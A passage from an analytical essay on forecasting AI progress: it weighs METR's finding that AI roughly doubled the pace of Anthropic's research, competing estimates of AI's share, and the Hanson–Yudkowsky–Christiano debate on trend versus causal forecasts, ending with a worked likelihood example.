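The unreleased models helped METR distinguish a lasting change from a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Claude Mythos was one large step and the pace was otherwise unchanged. The newer internal models make this less plausible. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well.

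METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question. One researcher said AI had led people to try many ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to Bot Mutiny, AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training, so most of its effect came from helping people get more done.

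AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower because it covers only well-specified tasks, whose answers a computer can usually grade.

### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR could not publish several key intermediate measures, its estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

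Outsiders can therefore examine the rise in AECI but not the case for attributing most of it to AI. They also can't check METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers this finding an important part of the result. Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

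The public figures had already lagged behind the private ones. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). It was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further gains. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. "Not yet twice" was true of that indicator, but an outside forecaster could reasonably have assumed a much lower figure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

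An earlier review by METR (2026) came closer to a successful prediction. In May, it criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR thinks it found such a speed-up in October. But it had based the warning on how research works, and had not estimated when the speed-up would happen or how large it would be.

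### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have raised researchers' output by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the gain in three steps. (Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.)

1. A model's ability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. The growth rates of the two therefore add up. Training compute kept growing at its old rate, so algorithms had to supply the whole increase. If they had supplied between half and two-thirds of the earlier growth, they would now have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.
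2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from experiments. Cotra combines them in a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights and assumes that computing power for experiments stayed on its old trend. The pace of research then rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. The human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the gain in labour is about tenfold.

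A tenfold gain here means each researcher does ten days' work in one day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

In informal polls at Anthropic in October, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. Employees answered by choosing an emoji, and doing their own tasks faster doesn't necessarily mean they produced more useful research. When METR (2026) surveyed AI users in May, the median person reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

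Tadepalli, whose estimates of λ/β appeared earlier, at first endorsed METR's findings and then changed position. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) asks what a laboratory would give up to keep its AI. Suppose that doubling the staff makes research 1.41 times as fast. Making every researcher seven times faster would then speed up research as much as having 49 times the staff, so a company should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. With a tenfold gain, the figure would be 99%. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to either trade.

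OpenAI did ask its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their team's computing power to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. Tadepalli calculates that this implies they work only about 1.3 times as fast with the newest AI as with GPT-5.2. This suggests that people report much smaller gains when asked what they would give up for the AI. The answers don't refute Cotra's figure, because they come from a different company and leave out whatever GPT-5.2 had already contributed.

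Tadepalli also objects to the assumption in the second step. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in computing power for experiments. When AI makes researchers more productive, extra experiments become more useful, so a sensible company would probably buy more of them. The table, which leaves out the third step, uses Cotra's function to show how much this matters when algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast.

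| Computing power for experiments, compared with its old trend | Gain in labour needed |
|---|---|
| On trend | 6.3 times |
| 1.5 times | 4.2 times |
| 2 times | 3.1 times |
| 2.5 times | 2.5 times |

Doubling the computing power halves the gain in labour needed to produce the result. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, concludes that accounting for computing power brings AI's share of the speed-up below 50%. AI could still be indirectly responsible if Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive. But a better model can raise every researcher's output as soon as it is available, whereas running more experiments requires more chips or taking chips from other uses.

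### Scoring the forecasts

A forecaster who extended Anthropic's line in October 2025 would have predicted a rise of about 15 points over the next year. The actual rise was about 29 points, according to METR's main estimate. A curve with a slowly rising growth rate would have done little better. In Kurzweil's fit to computer speed per dollar, for example, the growth rate takes about 57 years to double, so it barely changes in one year.

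Some people saw a faster trend and expected it to fade. The post *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR updated its measurements in January, noted that horizons were growing about tenfold a year but predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable fraction of spending on computing power. That slowdown could still come by the end of 2027, but METR had found no return to the older pace at Anthropic by October 2026.

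Forecasters who reasoned about causes also underestimated the speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Greenblatt had nonetheless taken the possibility of rapid AI progress seriously. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he had nearly doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, to a bit below 30%.

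The clearest miss came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its causal model lets AI do more of the research as AI improves, a feedback that trend lines leave out. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. (Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 in the AECI estimate gives about the same number.) When the group ran the model less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

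The group's older scenario, *AI 2027* (April 2025), did better, putting the same speed-up about five months later than METR measured it. But Naam compared its task lengths with OpenAI's internal work and found them far too long. Being nearly right about the speed-up is therefore weak evidence that the scenario had the causes right.

All these scores depend on METR's central estimate. If Anthropic's progress was only 1.3 times as fast as before, which METR would not find surprising, attributing 80% of the increase to AI gives a 1.24-fold speed-up. That is within Greenblatt's range and far below the level that the AI Futures Project had given a less than 4% chance.

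### Refitting the causal model

Lifland and colleagues then used several simple methods, as well as their causal model, to forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the world's best human team without AI.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
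| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising gain in research speed from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend employees' reported gains exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Causal model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The simple methods give later dates partly because most of them leave out any further speed-up from automation. They start from the pace of progress after the speed-up measured in 2026. A year earlier, they would have given even later dates, so they did not predict the speed-up, but they adjust to it without anyone having to know its cause.

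The causal model gives the earliest date, but its previous forecast had just missed badly. To refit it, Lifland and colleagues ran it with the old settings and kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate for November. In the most aggressive version, fewer than 400 of every 10,000 did. If the miss came from a mistaken account of how research works rather than from chance, those few histories may match the estimate for the wrong reasons.

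The result shows some sign of this. In the typical surviving history, AI was already as good as the median human researcher at choosing which research to pursue by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. When Lifland and colleagues also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the model gave later dates, because growth was slower in the histories that met both conditions.

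They considered both wrong parameter values and mistakes in the model's structure as explanations for the original error, but called the analysis "highly preliminary" and reached no strong conclusion. They do infer that each extra ECI point must recently have added more to research speed than earlier points did. A model that assumed a constant percentage gain per point would have matched the early data and then underestimated later research speed.

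Everyone who wrote the update now thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Compounding goes well beyond what METR measured, which was one change in the growth rate.

### Which links in the feedback loop look stronger?

Whether the acceleration compounds depends on the whole loop, and METR's evidence is more relevant to some parts of it than to others. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three links.

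**More capable models supply more research labour.** Davidson changed his mind most about the size of this effect. Useful labour seems to have risen much more than he would have expected from about two years' worth of progress on the index. This conclusion depends on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

**More labour produces more total research.** Davidson updated only slightly on this point. In his first version, he wrote that the doubling ruled out strong bottleneck views. Six days later he said it counted against only the most extreme of these views, in which extra labour barely helps unless growth in computing power accelerates too.

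In the earlier formula, with an elasticity of ½, equal weights and experiments on trend, extra labour can at most double research effort. But on the assumptions behind Cotra's first step, a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress requires algorithms to improve about 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast, so a bottleneck that severe should already have held Anthropic back. If Anthropic also ran far more experiments than the trend implied, as Tadepalli suspects, the bottleneck could still exist. The measurement is also compatible with a ceiling at several times today's pace, which Davidson always considered more plausible.

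**More research makes models more capable.** Davidson thinks this link is a bit stronger than he had believed, because some of the progress in late 2025 seems to have come from the same amount of research producing larger gains. Someone who doubts that AI supplied much extra labour has to attribute more of the progress to this link, unless hiring or the growth of computing power for experiments also sped up.

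Davidson considers an intelligence explosion more likely than he did before, but he is less confident than the AI Futures Project and says it "could still go either way". He adds that automating AI research would make progress much faster even if progress didn't keep accelerating.

### What one company and one year can show

The speed-up may also have a cause largely unrelated to AI doing research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts, the blogger responded to METR's assessment by comparing Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, and then stayed at the new pace. Nobody credited coding agents with that speed-up, since they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic had no such change in 2024 but had a very similar one in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic started large-scale training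 for reasoning later.

METR's allowance for other factors in late 2025 is consistent with this. Its reasons for thinking that AI has since become the main cause are mostly redacted, so outsiders can't easily choose between the two accounts. Under either account, extending Anthropic's old trend line would have failed to predict the speed-up. But the claim that the trend already includes feedback fails only if AI caused much of the speed-up. If a better training method caused it, this resembles the arrival of reasoning models at OpenAI, which extending a fitted line also failed to predict.

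Google DeepMind's progress is also some evidence against the feedback account. Tadepalli points out that its Gemini 4 models have caught up with the leaders on public benchmarks, although its results on research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's. If AI assistance were now the main factor in a laboratory's speed, DeepMind should have had trouble catching up. The comparison is only suggestive, because Anthropic and OpenAI may still have stronger unreleased models.

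Tadepalli also distinguishes automating AI research from building AI that outperforms experts in every field. People who expect a long wait for the second step often think it will require data from the physical world or from other professions, which faster AI research can't supply by itself. METR's assessment contains no evidence about that step, so it gives them little reason to change their minds.

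Anthropic's record contains only one change of pace, which isn't enough to tell whether progress has moved permanently to a faster exponential or begun a continuing acceleration. If reasoning training caused the change, AECI should keep rising by about 29 points a year until something else changes the rate. If feedback caused it and is strong enough to compound, the rate should rise again as the models improve. A second rise in the rate would be much harder to explain without feedback if computing power for experiments were still on its old trend and other laboratories were speeding up too.

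## How should a forecaster combine a trend with a causal account?

In 2026, people who extended trends and people who reasoned from causes both expected less progress than METR measured at Anthropic. That counts against relying on either method alone. Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano began arguing about how much weight each method deserves long before any such measurements existed.

### Which past cases count?

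Suppose a family wants to know how long its new kitchen will take. It could list the jobs and add up the days, which is called an inside view. Or it could take an outside view and estimate from similar past cases, such as how long the neighbours' kitchens took. The outside view is often more accurate because a list of jobs leaves out unforeseen delays.

In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a 2005 mailing-list post, Hanson drew on a chapter by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo to apply this distinction to technology. He asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the particular process that will produce an innovation instead of looking at how long similar innovations have taken. His forecast of another jump in economic growth is also an outside view, since it treats the spread of farming and the industrial revolution as earlier jumps of the same kind.

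Yudkowsky objected that the forecaster has to choose which past cases to compare. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he describes a commenter who grouped the singularity with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had allegedly never come true. Hanson grouped it with the rare jumps in growth, which have happened several times. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis", because each side can keep answering with another set of cases.

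Hanson has used more than one set of past cases. According to AI Impacts, he compared the current AI boom with earlier ones, saw no difference from an outside view, and thought AI was probably at least a century away. As of late 2026, that estimate looks much too long. But he had also used past jumps in growth to forecast another, probably within this century. The two forecasts are compatible only if something other than AI causes the next jump, and Hanson did expect uploaded human brains to cause it.

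Yudkowsky groups machine intelligence with natural selection and human intelligence, but thinks these cases are too few and too different to support a forecast by counting them. Hanson replied that inside and outside views differ in degree, and that a forecast depends on how well grounded the forecaster's concepts are. He added that his case had never rested on the growth jumps alone. His reply concedes a good deal, since it leaves room for a causal argument whose parts have been tested elsewhere.

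Rohin Shah, who joined a later round of the debate, suggested starting from the outside view. If one technology in twenty has had a sudden, very large effect, a forecaster would give the next one a 5% chance of doing the same, then adjust that figure, possibly by a lot, based on how the technology works. Rob Bensinger, another participant, answered that these details can make the starting figure irrelevant. Someone in 1800 who learned that a future bomb would work like the Sun could estimate its power better from a little physics than from the history of ships and buildings. I think both are right about the method. They disagree about whether AI is as different from earlier technology as a nuclear bomb is from gunpowder, and we can't settle that from the history of other technologies.

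### Christiano's default and Yudkowsky's objection

Christiano took up Hanson's side in a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, which the blogger Scott Alexander summarised in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano's main forecast is that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, and doubling it in four would take growth of about 19% a year. He reasons that before anyone can build an extraordinary machine, someone can build a slightly worse one that would already be very valuable.

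He also points to the many technologies that have improved smoothly, but he explains the pattern causally. When many people spend a lot of money on a problem, they use up the easy gains, so nobody can suddenly get far ahead. He expects jumps where few people are working.

Christiano's example is the board game Go. Go programs had been gaining about 200 rating points a year, with little investment, until the AI company DeepMind put a large team on the problem. Christiano estimated that DeepMind's AlphaZero program was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is 16 years of progress at the earlier rate in about five years. During the debate he first put AlphaZero five years ahead of the trend, and later raised this to about ten.

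Even Christiano's default depends on the amount of investment, and it could fail for AI if a small group found a powerful method that everyone else had neglected. Yudkowsky thinks important inventions often arrive this way, and gives the example of the Wright brothers, who didn't build a bigger version of an aeroplane that almost flew.

Yudkowsky's other objection is that people can always find a smooth trend after the fact. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the debate when it was published, pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts text. Another commenter, Gwern, replied that nobody could have predicted from those scores which abilities would appear when. Yudkowsky called the argument a "shell game" in which abilities jump, somebody finds a smooth trend underlying the jump, and people then use that trend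 to promise that future abilities will arrive smoothly.

Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. A rise from 5 to 15 looks the same on a logarithmic chart as a rise from 66 to 200, but the first leads only to a minor paper and the second changes society completely.

Christiano offered to forecast whatever Yudkowsky considered important, including revenue, jobs and benchmark scores. Yudkowsky mostly declined, because he would extend the same trend lines for the next few years. He agreed that trend forecasts had worked well for solar power and computer chips, and admitted that he couldn't have identified Go in advance as the trend that would break. At most, he might bet on a group of trends, expecting some to break upwards.

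Christiano then argued that if both methods give the same forecasts until shortly before the end, Yudkowsky can't claim that his has the better record. This seems to me the best point in the exchange. Christiano also admitted that the evolution of humans from apes was an awkward case for smooth progress, and he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

A few months later they found a question to bet on. Yudkowsky thought it a little more likely than Christiano did that an AI would soon win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Their forecasts were too close for the bet to settle much. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 20%. If the event happens, the odds in favour of the second forecaster double, but if it doesn't, the odds shift towards the first by only an eighth.

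Some of their other statements can now be checked more directly. Christiano expected AI to make human researchers gradually faster, well before it could do the research alone. Yudkowsky wrote that AI that is mediocre at improving itself might come only a month, or even an hour, before AI that is great at it. METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up while people were still essential to the most important parts of the work, which so far looks more like Christiano's description. Yudkowsky could reply that a tool for engineers isn't yet a machine improving itself, so the short interval he described hasn't begun. Christiano's forecast about world output is also still open, since the world economy is growing by only about 3% a year.

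### A procedure

The two men spent much of the exchange working out what they disagreed about. A forecaster can avoid some of that trouble by working in a fixed order.

1. **Choose the measure before looking at the fit.** Otherwise it is too easy to pick whichever measure gives a straight line. It should also be close to what people care about. In 1988 Moravec extended the trend in computing power and predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would match the human brain's power before 2010. Yudkowsky credits him with getting the hardware right, but human-level AI also needed algorithms, which weren't on the chart.
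2. **Publish the trend with error bars from hindcasts**, as Farmer and Lafond did for technology costs. Any causal account then has a definite forecast to beat, and everyone knows how large a surprise has to be before it means something.
3. **List the inputs behind the trend and how fast each has grown.** For AI these include researchers, computing power for training, computing power for experiments, and the help that AI itself gives. Then ask which of them could change during the forecast period. If none is likely to, the trend deserves most of the weight.
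4. **Make the causal account name an observable, a date and a size of departure.** "Progress will speed up once AI does the research" can't turn out wrong, because there is always more time for it to happen. "Task lengths will double at least six times in the next three years" can.
5. **Score both forecasts, including in the years when nothing unusual happens.** People remember the trends that broke. A method that predicts a break every year will eventually be right about one, and only its record in the quiet years shows what that success was worth.

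Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make some similar recommendations in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. (Language models drafted most of it under the direction of the researchers, who checked and revised it.) They want governments to decide in advance which observations would make them rethink their plans. Two of their examples are AI completing several-week software projects by itself and AI automating more than half of AI research. Such triggers cover the observable in step 4, but a forecaster still has to say when to expect it and how much faster progress would then be.

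The last step is currently the hardest to carry out. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has few resolved forecasts for checking a method.

### A worked example

Suppose the length of the tasks that AI can do has a current doubling time of seven months. One hypothesis is that this doubling time stays fixed. The other is that AI's help with research makes each doubling 10% shorter than the one before, so the next takes 7 months, the one after that 6.3, and so on.

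With a fixed doubling time, there are t/7 doublings after t months. With shrinking ones, the first n doublings take 70 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months in total, so the number of doublings after t months is

n = ln(1 − t/70) / ln(0.9)

Suppose also that measurements have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The likelihood ratio tells us how many times more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under the other. If the result falls exactly on the faster curve, and d is the gap between the two predictions in doublings, the ratio in favour of the faster curve is

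e^(d² / (2 × 0.5²)) = e^(2d²)

| Months from now | Doublings, fixed | Doublings, shrinking | Ratio of the two task lengths | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 24 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 8 |
| 36 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 350 |

A year of data provides almost no evidence about which curve is right. After two years, a result exactly on the faster curve is only about twice as probable under the faster curve as under the slower one. After three years, it is about 350 times as probable, because the gap between the curves roughly triples in the third year and the ratio depends on the exponential of the gap's square.

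Two people who start by giving the faster hypothesis a 20% and an 80% chance would be at 32% and 88% after the 24-month result. They would still disagree, and neither would have made a mistake. The 36-month result alone would have moved them to about 99% and 99.9%. Like people in the early rows of this table, Christiano and Yudkowsky could accept all the same data and still expect very different futures.

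Before the results come in, a forecaster who gives the faster hypothesis a 20% chance should keep both forecasts and weight them by probability. Averaging the two curves would give 5.5 doublings at 36 months, which isn't the most likely result under either hypothesis. The chance of more than six doublings by then is 4% with a fixed doubling time and 96% under the faster hypothesis. Weighted 80 to 20, it is about 23%. The difference between 4% and 23% matters to someone who has to prepare for that outcome.

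The figure of 350 depends heavily on the assumed error, though. If the error is a full doubling instead of half of one, the ratio at 36 months falls to about 4. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 corresponds to an error of about 0.9 doublings, so an error near a full doubling is realistic for the longest tasks. The example also keeps the error the same size over time, whereas errors in a trend tend to accumulate.

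A high ratio also counts only against the hypothesis that the forecaster compared. A single, lasting drop in the doubling time to 5.25 months would also give 6.9 doublings after 36 months, so this result couldn't distinguish it from a continuing acceleration. Telling them apart would take more measurements, since the two would differ by about 0.6 doublings at 24 months and nearly 2 at 48.

### Forecasts that only a causal account can give

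A causal account often adds nothing to a forecast. If everyone expects research effort to keep growing at its old rate, Jones's model of research gives the same forecast as the trend but takes much more work. A causal account may even do worse than the trend, as Nordhaus's combination of Wright's and Moore's laws did. Deriving progress from an input also doesn't help much if the input is just as hard to predict as progress.

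A causal account is useful for working out what would happen if an input changed. Suppose people do all the research on a technology that doubles every seven months. Half of them leave tomorrow, and the workforce then grows at its old percentage rate. The fitted curve gives the same forecast as before.

Jones's model gives a different forecast. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers (λ = 1), halving that number immediately halves the growth rate and lengthens the doubling time from 7 months to 14. Later growth depends on how fast the workforce had been growing. The table compares two histories that would have produced the same curve.

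| Case | Doublings after 24 months | Doublings after 36 months | Eventual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 3.4 | 5.1 | None |
| Half leave; workforce had doubled every 10.5 months | 2.3 | 3.8 | 10.5 months |
| Half leave; workforce had doubled every 5.25 months | 2.7 | 4.4 | 5.25 months |

If half the researchers leave, the growth rate falls and then gradually recovers, because the research they didn't do leaves easier ideas for later. But the technology never catches up with its old path. The loss sets the workforce back by one doubling, so progress ends up behind by as long as that doubling takes. A forecaster can work this out before anyone leaves, but needs the hiring figures as well as the curve.

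Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers need forecasts that show how their choices would affect the outcome. Telling a minister that an event has a 20% chance doesn't help much in choosing a policy, because it doesn't show whether the policy would change that chance. They suggest asking how the forecast changes under different levels of investment or different diplomatic agreements. A government considering a limit on computing power, for example, would want one forecast with the limit and one without.

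These forecasts also need error bars, usually wider ones. As Lucas warned, the numbers in a model can change when people respond to a policy. A laboratory that had to cut half its researchers would probably keep the better ones and drop its least promising projects, so progress might slow by less than the table implies.

A record of conditional forecasts is also hard to build, because most of the conditions, such as halving a research workforce, never occur. But laboratories often move staff and computing power between projects, and a forecaster who wrote down the expected effect of each move beforehand could learn fairly quickly whether the causal account was any good.
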